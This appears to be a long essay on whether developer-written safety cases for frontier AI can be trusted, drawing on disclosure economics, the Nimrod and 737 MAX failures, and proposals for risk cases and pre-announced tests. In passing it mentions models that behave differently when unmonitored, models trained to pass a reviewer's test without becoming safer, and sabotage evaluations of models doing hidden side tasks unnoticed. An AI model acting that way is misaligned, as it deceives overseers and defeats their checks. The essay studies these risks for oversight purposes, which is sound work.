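*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies a dispute in which an arbitrator decides how much a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can check whatever the two sides submit but not how much they know. Shin says the unravelling argument then has "no force", and he works out how the arbitrator's rule should change as the two sides become better or worse informed. Silence is a worse sign from a party that almost certainly has evidence than from one that probably has none, which suggests that doubt should count more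 heavily against the better-informed side.

This supports premise 2 better than the efficiency argument does, because it would hold even if the regulator could investigate cheaply. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) makes a version of the efficiency argument for courts, which is that a well-placed burden of proof reduces the cost of getting information to the judge.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that an arbitrator does strictly better by hearing both sides than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two sides. This is because hearing both sides lets the arbitrator place the burden of proof effectively. So even a government institute that knew as much as the developer might do better to hear the developer's argument than to write the safety case itself. But Shin's arbitrator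 hears two opposing parties, and a safety case usually comes from one.

A strict standard removes much of the problem. Suppose the regulator allows a release only if it expects the model's safety to be at least 0.9. In this example, the regulator never expects more than 0.5 from a developer that stays silent, so a developer with bad evidence gains nothing by hiding it. The regulator still does not learn how dangerous the model is, but it blocks the release.

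Real safety cases always disclose something, however. A developer might report a dozen evaluations but not mention whether the model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored. The reviewer can't tell whether nobody ran that test or the result was bad. Because the other results are good, the reviewer may assume the missing one would have been about average, and so give the developer undeserved credit for that part of the case.

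### Reasons not to look

In the example, whether the developer has evidence depends on chance, but in practice it depends largely on what the developer chooses to test. A duty to disclose may then make the developer prefer to know less.

Suppose that the regulator can see whether a developer has tested its model, and that the law requires the developer to publish the result. Safety is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the regulator requires an expected safety of 0.4, an untested model passes, because the regulator expects 0.5. A tested model has a 40 per cent chance of failing, so the developer is better off not testing, even if testing is free. If the regulator requires 0.6, an untested model always fails and a tested one has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so the developer tests.

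The duty to disclose is the same in both cases, but the developer behaves differently depending on whether the regulator would let an untested model through. The lower standard resembles the view, opposed in *Shifting the burden of proof*, that a model is safe if testers have found nothing wrong with it. Under that view, a company can make its model look safer by running fewer tests.

The incentive to look for problems is probably weaker after release. A company that already has permission to sell a model has little to gain from searching old records for them, unless it expects someone else to find them first.

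Closer supervision can also backfire. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) analyse a regulator that relies on banks' own risk models. A bank can produce several models and show the regulator only some of them. The regulator can find the others by monitoring the bank, but monitoring leads the bank to produce less information. Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that a high level of monitoring is desirable when the bank's private gain from more information is either very large or very small.

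Some tests of AI models probably fall at each end of that range. A developer needs to know how well its model writes code in order to sell it, so it will measure that even under close monitoring. It has much less commercial reason to pay for an expensive study of whether the model could help make a rare toxin, and might never do so voluntarily, in which case monitoring has little to discourage. The difficult cases are tests that a company would run out of curiosity or caution but would drop if it had to hand over every result.

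A developer can also test badly on purpose, or only as well as it has to. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models an informed party that chooses in private what to find out. Its abstract example is easily adapted to AI safety. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks a model has a 25 per cent chance of being safe. The developer can run any test in secret and for free, but it can prove to the reviewer only that the chance is at least 50 per cent. The developer's payoff is 0 if the reviewer's final estimate is below 40 per cent, 1 if it is at least 40 but below 80 per cent, and 3 if it is 80 per cent or more.

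If the reviewer could watch the testing, the developer would choose a demanding test that the model passes 31 per cent of the time, and a pass would mean an 80 per cent chance of safety. But when the reviewer can't watch, the developer is better off secretly switching to an easier test, because the model passes it more often and the proof looks the same. The reviewer expects this and believes only what the proof shows. In the only equilibrium, the developer runs a test that the model passes half the time, and a pass means exactly a 50 per cent chance of safety.

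Unravelling works, in that the reviewer learns everything the developer found out, but the developer has chosen to find out less than it could have. The developer also ends up worse off, with an average payoff of 0.5 instead of about 0.94, because nobody would have believed a better test. If it could also prove that the chance of safety was at least 90 per cent, it would choose a test good enough to provide that proof. What a reviewer can check therefore affects both what the developer chooses to learn and what it reports.

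Escudé also finds that if the informed party can't prove anything better than what the other side already believed, there is always an equilibrium in which it learns and reports nothing, and the informed party prefers that equilibrium. Developers may currently be in this position on whether a model would behave well unobserved. In Escudé's model, the best rule for the reviewer is to make only conclusive good news credible, because the developer then learns the whole truth. That is poor advice for frontier AI, because the developer in his model can learn the truth without spending anything, whereas no company can yet get a conclusive answer however much it spends.

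### Knowledge that the reviewer cannot check

Buyers can easily check the number of apples in a box or the weight of a diamond. Grossman contrasts these with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical training to understand. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but nobody can check that claim.

Much of what a developer knows resembles the doctor's contribution, and some of it is tacit, so even a trained reviewer would not get it from a document. The case may then rely on a sentence such as "our experts are confident that the remaining risk is low". Any developer can write that sentence, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading it and can't conclude anything if it is missing. A careful company cannot show that its confidence is better founded than a careless rival's.

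Grossman's solution for such cases is a warranty. A manufacturer can't easily describe how well it has built a car, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down. If a seller offers less than a complete warranty, buyers can infer that the car is more likely to fail. Similarly, a lawyer who can't easily explain why she lost some earlier cases can charge $1,000 if she loses and $10,000 if she wins.

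An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for specified harm that its model causes. That might work for ordinary losses, such as files that an agent deletes by mistake. A reviewer would learn much less from a promise to cover catastrophes, because a company that might not survive one can promise to pay for it without expecting to do so. Grossman also assumes that the customer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but criminals who misuse a model are customers who make harm more likely. And his argument depends on buyers refusing a bad contract, while people who have never used the model have no contract to refuse.

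### Cases written too late

These economic models all assume that evidence still exists when the time comes to disclose it. Evidence from the development of an AI model may be lost unless somebody records it at the time.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, make the related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI come too late. They say much of the literature refers only to deployment or covers development in limited detail. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start developing a system and update it until the system goes out of service. The AI cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because it did nothing bad in pre-release tests.

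The York authors compare this with aircraft. Manufacturers test how well a propeller withstands a bird strike, but an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and such tests are only one step in the argument for its safety. The York authors think a developer who tested only the finished product and then called it safe would not satisfy any other safety-critical industry.

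Suppose that halfway through training, testers find that a model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous bacterium. The developer trains it to refuse such requests. Months later, somebody starts writing the safety case and reports that the finished model refuses 99 per cent of them. From the earlier finding, the reviewer would have learned that the model may still have the ability, and that the important question is how easily somebody could undo the refusals. But the finding is in an old message, and the tester who wrote it has left. Nobody has lied, and the developer may believe that it has reported everything. In the worked example's terms, starting late lowers *h*.

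Starting early has another advantage, which the York paper doesn't discuss. Staff who record a problem on the day they find it usually don't know yet whether it will help or hurt the final argument, so they have less reason to leave it out.

Feakins and his co-authors recommend hazard logs, which track each hazard and, through a linked system, who has to deal with it. They think AI developers are already well placed to keep such logs because they publish evaluations, blog posts and system cards (reports on a model's risks and safeguards, published with the model). That seems too generous, because a system card contains what the company decided to publish after it knew how everything had turned out, while a hazard log is useful mainly for the entries made before then.

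Although they criticize the AI literature, they accept that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps throughout a system's life, and that later work by Hilton and colleagues mentions steps during development. But they object to Hilton and colleagues' idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, the first main stage of training, because the stages affect one another and a reviewer should judge the system as a whole.

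A separate early safety case helps disclosure because it commits the developer in writing before it knows the later results, and the final case can then refer back to it. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 partly meet this aim by calling for a safety case before training starts. A case written then can't include what training reveals, so somebody would have to keep adding to it.

The York authors also answer the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but Greenblatt's worry is more convincing when someone assembles the case in the last few weeks before release, looking for evidence to support a decision the company has already made.

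### Duties that would bring more out

A duty to write a safety case does not guarantee any of the conditions for unravelling. A few more specific duties would come closer.

The most direct option is a duty to run certain tests, such as the one the European chemicals law REACH imposes on manufacturers. If every developer has to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, the reviewer knows that a result exists. For that question *h* is 1, and the reviewer can infer that a withheld result is bad. The developer also can't choose to stay ignorant. But the duty covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, and a developer can satisfy it with a weak test. Given what Schuett and colleagues say about elicitation, regulators can't easily prescribe a good test either. A reasonable compromise would be for the law to name the question and require the developer to state in advance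 how it will test and how much effort it will put in.

A duty to keep logs of training runs and internal use would let a reviewer check a developer's claim that there is no evidence. The developer must not be able to alter the logs, and the duty to keep them must come with a duty to search them. OpenAI had the record of the Medicare breach for weeks before anyone there is known to have read it. In the worked example, a developer in that position would count as a quiet developer without evidence, even though the evidence is on its own computers.

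A rule could also require the developer to list every safety test it has started, including those it abandoned. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme assumption. A complete list would make it more realistic, particularly if the computers that run the tests add the entries automatically. But the list alone might lead companies to run fewer tests, the effect that Leitner and Yilmaz found in banks. It would work better for tests that the law already requires, since companies have to run those anyway.

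A long list also takes time to read. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of reports, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the other reports are no better than the worst one shown. A reviewer could do the same, but would need the legal power to reject a safety case because of what the developer left out.

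## The developer's interest in its own argument

A developer that discloses every test result can still write a misleading safety case, because it also interprets the results and wants to release the model. Premise 4 is that this interest does not undermine the argument, or at least that other people can limit the damage.

The developer's interest can do harm in several ways. A company may deliberately pick the evidence that suits it. Its staff may honestly read mixed evidence in favour of the conclusion their employer wants. Or they may write whatever they expect the reviewer to accept, without thinking much about whether it describes the system. People often call all of this "bias", but the remedies differ. A reviewer who can see the full record may catch a company that picks its evidence, but an honest author with a bias would gladly hand over the full record and still be wrong.

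### One pass out of five attempts

Suppose a safe model passes a test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe model passes it 30 per cent of the time. Before the test, the reviewer thinks the model is as likely to be safe as not. The developer announces the test, runs it once, and the model passes. Out of 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, 90 of the safe models and 30 of the unsafe ones would pass, so the chance that this one is safe is 90 ÷ 120, or 75 per cent.

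Now suppose the developer repeats the test until the model passes, up to five times, and reports only the pass. A safe model almost certainly passes at least once. An unsafe one fails all five times with probability 0.7⁵, about 17 per cent, so 83 per cent of unsafe models also pass. The chance that a model is safe after a reported pass is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.83), or about 55 per cent. The developer has said nothing false, but the reported pass now raises the chance of safety by only 5 percentage points instead of 25.

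| Attempts allowed | Chance that the model is safe, if the reviewer knows only that it passed within that many attempts | Chance that it is safe, if the record shows that it passed only on the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 66% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 6% |
| 5 | 55% | 0.1% |

A model that fails four times and then passes has about one chance in 800 of being safe. A reviewer who thinks the pass was the only run would put the chance at 75 per cent.

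The figures assume that the attempts are independent. Repeated runs of an identical test would probably agree more often than independent attempts would, so rerunning it would mislead the reviewer less than the table suggests. But a developer can also choose among prompts, scoring methods and versions of the model, which gives it far more than five attempts.

A developer can bias its safety evidence without intending to. Suppose a tester runs a test once and looks closely at the result only if the model fails, because a failure would hold up the release. Failures often have an innocent explanation, such as an ambiguous prompt. Say half of all models are safe, and 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of unsafe ones pass at first. If she finds good reasons to count half of the failures as passes, those rates rise to 95 and 65 per cent, and the chance that a model that passes is safe falls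 from 75 to 59 per cent. She may be right about most of the failures she sets aside. Her mistake is not examining the passes as closely, since some of them are flukes too.

Writing for the reviewer can also make a test uninformative. If the developer knows which test the reviewer trusts, it can train the model until it passes that test. If the training teaches unsafe models to pass as often as safe ones without making them safer, a reviewer who thought the model 50 per cent likely to be safe before the test should think the same after a pass. This holds even if the developer announced the test, ran it once and published everything.

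### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), has become the standard account of a safety case that went wrong.

The fuel most likely came from a valve that let a full tank overflow, and it ignited on a hot-air duct. Both parts were working as designed. Since the 1960s the design had allowed fuel to reach pipes at about 400 degrees. The safety case, completed in 2005, was the best opportunity to notice this, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

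The organisations that wrote the Nimrod safety case knew a good deal about the aircraft. According to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, they were the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave went further, saying that the ministry had outsourced the case entirely to the manufacturer. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of his report quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base, RAF Kinloss, took part, and very few people there knew the document existed.

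Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they thought they were writing down what they already knew. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the errors that resulted. It is guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the government set up after the report.

| What the authors wrote | What was true of the aircraft |
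|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire later started | The area had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and did not cover some parts at all |
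| A given fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the aircraft on operations had about one leak a fortnight |

Any aircrew could have corrected the error about the duct, and the maintenance staff knew about the insulation and the leaks. Those mistakes fit the usual argument about knowledge, since the authors did not know what the people closest to the aircraft knew. The lack of a fire suppression system is different because it was part of the design, which the manufacturer should have known better than anybody. The manufacturer had the information but did not use it, because nobody thought the question was open.

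A frontier developer may similarly reason that its next model is safe because it is much like the last five, which caused no disaster. That argument is weaker for AI than it was for the Nimrod, because a new model may have abilities that none of the earlier ones had.

Honest bias probably doesn't explain everything. Haddon-Cave's report also found "incompetence, complacency and cynicism". When the ministry accepted the case, 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and the contractor had not classified more than 30 per cent of them. The parties signed it off during a PowerPoint session. A case with these gaps could satisfy a contract, but it could not have convinced an attentive reader.

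Haddon-Cave found the same habits in military safety cases generally. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and give them what he called a "thud factor". The writers followed a mechanical format and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. In some consultancies, secretaries had done the writing. Auditors checked whether a firm had followed the process rather than whether the argument was any good. Similar complaints had come up outside the military, in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

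The nuclear industry has the same problem, although it has used safety cases for longer than any other. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, warns its inspectors about cases that reflect a "good news culture" and play down uncertainty. When a case relies on expert judgement, that judgement usually favours keeping the plant as it is, without further work or spending. ONR points out that sound judgement must sometimes go the other way. When a developer relies on its experts' confidence, a reviewer of frontier AI could use this as a rough check by asking how often the same experts have told the company that a model was not ready. Their confidence is poor evidence if they have never done so.

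### What "home-grown" meant

Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases should be succinct, proportionate, easy to understand and "home-grown". He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the cases, including those that industry was already writing. The manufacturer was an outsider in his scheme, so "home-grown" doesn't support developer-written safety cases, though an advocate might cite it because a company that writes its own case isn't leaving the job to consultants.

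He had a good reason to choose the services. He quoted Sir Clive Loader, then a senior RAF commander, who held that the air and ground crews know most about how the aircraft are flown and have the greatest personal interest in their safety. An author with that knowledge and interest needs little supervision. Frontier AI has no such group. The people who know most about a model work for a company that earns money by releasing it, and the people who would suffer from a catastrophe mostly know nothing about it. A developer's staff would suffer too, but each of them would bear a tiny share of the harm while receiving a full salary.

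In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each write a safety argument for their own part of the work. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting, whereas military aircraft do varied and often dangerous things. General-purpose AI is closer to the military case, because customers keep finding new uses for it.

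### Whether safety cases bias the people who write them

Some critics think the safety case method itself is at fault, not just bad safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011. People look for evidence that supports what they have set out to show and give it more weight than evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Somebody whose task is to show that a system is safe will therefore tend to find that it is. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis.

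Haddon-Cave had the same worry about goal-structured notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a tree with the conclusion at the top and the support underneath. Since the diagram starts with "the system is safe", its author may work backwards from that conclusion. Haddon-Cave had seen drawings several yards long, and he thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

The best-known version of this objection for AI is Ryan Greenblatt's. He fears that having researchers argue that a model is safe will have bad effects on their reasoning. He also expects that if AI advances quickly, companies will be unable to make strong safety cases and will probably go ahead anyway. He worries that people will then build tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change anyone's plans if they were bad. He would prefer them to collect evidence of risk that outsiders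 can understand, particularly because experts disagree so much about how large the risks are.

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, reports the opposite experience. He expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they make people think more clearly, and says that working on them improved his own thinking. When he asked what a complete argument would have to rule out, he noticed that an AI system might go wrong too rarely for tests to catch it but often enough to matter in use. One copy might then pass on whatever had turned it against people to all the others. Evaluating the model's behaviour would not have led him to this problem.

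Both views could be right, because they describe different tasks. A researcher who asks what would have to be true for a model to be safe is likely to find gaps, while an employee who has to explain on a short deadline why a finished product is safe is likely to cover them up. Greenblatt's objection is most convincing where the author cannot realistically conclude that the model is unsafe.

Defenders can also say that a written argument is easier to attack than a vague feeling of confidence, but this helps only if somebody who knows the system reads the argument and is free to object. The Nimrod safety case contained a definite but false claim that a suppression system protected the bay. A mechanic at Kinloss could have quickly refuted it, but no mechanic read it. The full safety case was accessible only from one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The claim may have made matters worse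 for people who did read it. The Military Aviation Authority notes that a false assurance of this kind can discourage any further thought about the fire.

Clymer agrees with Greenblatt, though, that companies should for now publish risk reports, which describe the dangers a company has observed without trying to convince everyone that the system is safe. Safety cases, Clymer says, take more work and restrict releases much more. Anthropic has published a pilot risk report on the danger that its own models might sabotage work inside the company. Companies probably do write more honestly in risk reports, but partly because less depends on them. A company can describe a serious risk in one and release the model the same day, whereas a missing or unconvincing safety case is supposed to stop the release.

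### Pressure from money and rivals

An author's reluctance to report bad news depends on the consequences of reporting it. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after the design is final. By then a redesign is too expensive or politically unacceptable, so they collect whatever evidence there is and explain that the system doesn't quite work as intended but is all right for some other reason.

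Once a frontier developer has paid for a long training run, it loses months of revenue if the safety case fails, and a rival may release first. Greenblatt thinks a company that could not make a strong safety case would be unlikely to slow down voluntarily. The Robens committee likewise thought that competition made voluntary limits on factory noise unreliable.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 count the safety case in managers' performance reviews, to give managers a reason to take safety seriously. The effect will depend on what the company rewards. The incentive could work as OpenAI hopes if managers do well when their staff find a serious problem early, but if they do well when the case is accepted on time, they have a new reason to want a persuasive document.

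Less competition would not be enough by itself to make a developer's safety argument reliable. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed through complacency and because a contractor had a document to deliver, even though nobody was racing to build a rival aircraft.

### What the accident record can and cannot show

Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, gives the simplest argument that industries requiring safety cases have fewer accidents: major accidents kept happening in the North Sea oil industry, and they stopped after safety cases became compulsory.

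That is encouraging but not conclusive, because major accidents are rare in any case. If one would happen every 15 years on average with no change in safety, the chance of seeing none between 1992, when the new regulations were introduced, and 2021 would still be about 14 per cent. Some of the improvement may also be due to other changes, including detailed rules such as the one on emergency shutdown valves.

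The Nimrod accident does not show that safety cases cause accidents, since the aircraft would presumably have flown without one. Inquiries also give a lopsided picture because they follow disasters. They don't examine a good safety case that led an engineer to move a pipe, or a poor one for an aircraft that never crashed.

Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence of whether safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce, although most practitioners consider them effective. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed safety case practice in six British industries to decide whether healthcare should adopt it. They recommended that hospitals use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. Greenblatt and Clymer want something similar for AI.

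In *Safety Cases*, Habli (2020) treats the lack of evidence as a possible crisis for the field, even though he is one of the York authors who want AI developers to follow established safety case practice more closely. He proposes finding out what people need from a safety case, then how the practice is supposed to meet that need, and only then measuring whether it does. A small experiment could do part of this for AI. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same test records with several flaws hidden in them, and ask one group to argue that the model is safe and the other to list the ways it might be dangerous. They would then count the flaws each group reports. If Leveson and Greenblatt are right, the second group should find more.

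### Changing the author, or giving the author an opponent

If someone other than the developer wrote the safety argument, the developer would have less influence over it, but some of the developer's knowledge of the model would be lost. Each remedy for the developer's conflict of interest has to be judged on both effects.

The mildest remedy is to have a separate team inside the company write the case. The team can read the training records and incident logs, so it loses almost no internal evidence. It loses some tacit knowledge, such as a tester's sense that a low score was wrong, unless the testers help with the writing. Haddon-Cave wanted front-line staff to have a major role for this reason, and senior executives told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. A separate team should help with honest bias, since its members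 have not spent a year making the model work. It helps less with deliberate selection of evidence, because the team still works for the same executives and benefits from the company's revenue.

An independent author outside the company is likely to know far less about the system. Haddon-Cave complained that outside consultants might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about, and a railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using consultants was "completely ineffective". ONR also reports safety cases that do not match the real plant because their authors were unfamiliar with it. Consultants are also not really independent if the company they are writing about chooses and pays them.

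A government institute would have a different interest, but it would depend on the developer for records and would be less familiar with the model than the developer's staff. The loss of knowledge would vary across parts of the case. Officials may know things the developer does not about how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so an outside author might add more knowledge there than it lost. But an outsider starts with almost no knowledge of how the model behaves during training.

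Another option is to leave the developer's case as it is and have someone else write a "risk case" arguing that the system is too dangerous to release. Clymer and others proposed this for AI in 2024, and Buhl and colleagues made a similar suggestion. It answers Leveson directly, because one author now has the task of showing that the system is unsafe. It also supplies the skill of challenging a safety case rather than assembling one, which Kelly found was often missing.

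The York paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that industry authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. The second point is correct, but the first claims more than the record supports. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014) shows that the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, at least in principle. One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases". Haddon-Cave's risk case was a single short document confirming that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable, and the new name was meant to remind the people writing it to manage risk and not assume safety. The ministry turned down the name and had no opposing document to consider, so its decision is very weak evidence about whether one would work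 for AI.

How well an opponent does depends on what it can see. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, and the developer runs the test five times but shows the reviewer only one pass. An opponent that can see all five results will show the reviewer any failure. If there are none, the chance that the model is safe rises from 55 per cent to 99.6 per cent. If there is at least one, the chance falls to 33 per cent. An opponent that cannot see the results has nothing to show, and the chance stays at 55 per cent.

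Before release, an outside opponent without access to the model is nearly useless. A company's own red team may be the better choice, provided that it can report to the reviewer without its managers' permission. Very little knowledge is lost this way, because the opponent adds to the developer's account instead of replacing it. But the reviewer gets two partisan documents, and the opponent may exaggerate just as the developer does, because someone whose job is to find danger will also explain away a few passed tests.

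Announcing tests in advance loses the least knowledge, because the author stays the same. In the example, it raises the figure for a pass from 55 per cent back to 75. The developer would have to say beforehand which version of the model it will test, how many times, and what counts as a failure. Otherwise, the tester who sets aside half the failures could keep doing so. The developer would also have to record its trial runs, because a company that tries twenty tests in private and then announces the one its model passes has only moved the selection to an earlier stage.

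Announcing tests in advance suits narrow questions that a test can settle, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. It works badly for exploratory work, because the most worrying discoveries are often ones that nobody planned to look for, and a strict plan might discourage testers from following up something odd. A developer could deal with that by labeling unplanned results, so that a reviewer could give a surprising failure full weight and treat a surprising success more cautiously. Announcing a test also gives the developer time to train the model to pass it. To reduce this risk, the developer can announce only the kind of test and let someone outside the training team choose the questions, but that person has to know the model well enough to ask hard ones.

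## How a less informed regulator can check the argument

A rival author or a test announced in advance helps only if the reviewer can judge the result. According to premise 5, a reviewer who knows less than the developer can still tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Buhl and colleagues treat the capacity to review safety cases as something developers and regulators still have to build. They add that critics in other industries think adequate safety cases are very difficult to write and that reviewing them effectively is also very difficult.

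### Why checking can be easier than producing

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. Schuett and colleagues assume that safety practices are likewise easier to check than to devise.

A regulator who knows less than the developer can still check parts of a safety case. Suppose a developer writes that its model can't break into a bank's network, because no tester ever got it to. An outsider who gets the model to do it once has refuted the claim, and the regulator needs very little expertise to follow a recording of the break-in. If the outsider fails, the regulator learns much less, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. Evidence that a model is dangerous is therefore usually easier to check than evidence that it is safe, which makes up most of a safety case. An opponent who writes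 a "risk case" has an advantage, because a regulator with little knowledge can check the opponent's best evidence.

A reviewer can also check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence without knowing how to run models. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The nonprofit METR pointed out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest probability the staff could choose was "less than 50 per cent", so their answers were consistent with any chance from zero to a half. Noticing this doesn't require knowing how Anthropic trained the model, but METR could do so only because Anthropic had sent it the questionnaire.

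A regulator can also compare several companies' documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was 34. A company that adopted the strongest commitment found among the 12 on each criterion would score 54 per cent. A regulator could therefore ask for frameworks that score three times the median without devising any commitments itself, by requiring each company to promise what another already has.

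But comparison can't take anyone past the best current practice, which is still poor on these criteria. Many of the commitments are also too vague to check, because companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and nobody can show that a company has failed to consider something.

### Two hundred items of evidence

Suppose a safety case cites 200 items of evidence, and the developer has misreported ten of them. The reviewer has time to check 20 and picks them at random. She misses all the errors only if all ten lie among the 180 items that she doesn't check. The first does so with probability 180/200, the second with probability 179/199, and so on, which gives

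(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34.

She therefore has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

| What the reviewer faces | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| Ten misreported items, and she checks 10 of the 200 | 41% |
| Ten misreported items, and she checks 20 | 66% |
| Ten misreported items, and she checks 50 | 95% |
| Ten misreported items, but she would recognise only five of them, and she checks 20 | 41% |
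| One misreported item, and she checks 20 | 10% |
| Ten items that the developer left out, and she checks 20 | 0% |

A reviewer who recognises only half of the errors does no better with 20 checks than a fully competent one with 10. Random checks also work badly if the whole argument depends on one false item, so she should always check the most important items and choose at random only among the rest.

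The risk of getting caught can deter deliberate misreporting if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the developer gains *G* when the reviewer accepts a false case and loses *L* when she finds an error. If she has a 66% chance of finding it, the developer's average gain is 0.34*G* − 0.66*L*, which is negative whenever *L* is more than about half of *G*. If the developer can simply correct the item and resubmit, *L* is close to zero and the check is not a deterrent. No penalty can deter an author who believes the false item is true.

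A reviewer who finds one error in 20 claims should expect roughly ten in a case of 200, so correcting that one isn't enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains a small example of this reasoning. Anthropic had told METR privately about flaws in the method of an experiment on how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring, but METR also became slightly more inclined to think that other experiments had problems nobody had caught.

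The last row of the table describes the most serious limit. Suppose the developer ran 260 tests and left the 60 with the worst results out of the safety case. The reviewer could check all 200 results in the case and find every one accurate. But if she drew 20 tests at random from the full log of 260, she would have a better than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one that the case omits. Access to the log would help her find omitted tests far more than extra staff would, provided the log is complete.

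### Judging the people instead

When regulators can't judge a technology, they may judge the people who build it. John Downer's *Trust and Technology* (2010) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this when it certifies new airliners. The FAA leaves much of the work to the manufacturer's own engineers, who check their colleagues' designs on the agency's behalf. Downer, a sociologist, thinks there is a deeper reason for this than the usual explanations of staff shortages and industry influence: technical assessments depend on tacit knowledge that outsiders can't fully acquire. In his view, the FAA therefore has to leave the technical questions to people who have that knowledge, and can only decide whom to trust.

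If Downer is right, premise 5 is partly false even in aviation, because reviewers judge the authors rather than the argument. The approach can still work if reviewers have good reason to trust the authors. Airliners became extremely safe during decades when manufacturers' employees did much of the certification.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this arrangement. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it a false reading.

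The US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw the roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who did this work. Official inquiries later found several things that the FAA, or the part of it that needed to know, had not learned.

- During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.
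- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House of Representatives' transport committee, which reported in 2020, found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.
- In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. A jury later acquitted the only one of them to stand trial.

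According to the 2021 agreement, other FAA officials knew about the more powerful version, but the group that dealt with training did not. OpenAI had a similar internal knowledge gap after the Medicare breach.

The FAA had the legal authority to ask for any of these documents and to refuse the certificate, but it had no reason to ask because it had formed its view of MCAS while the system was small. A reviewer of an AI model can make the same mistake if the developer keeps training the model after the review, so the developer should have to report any change that might affect the argument.

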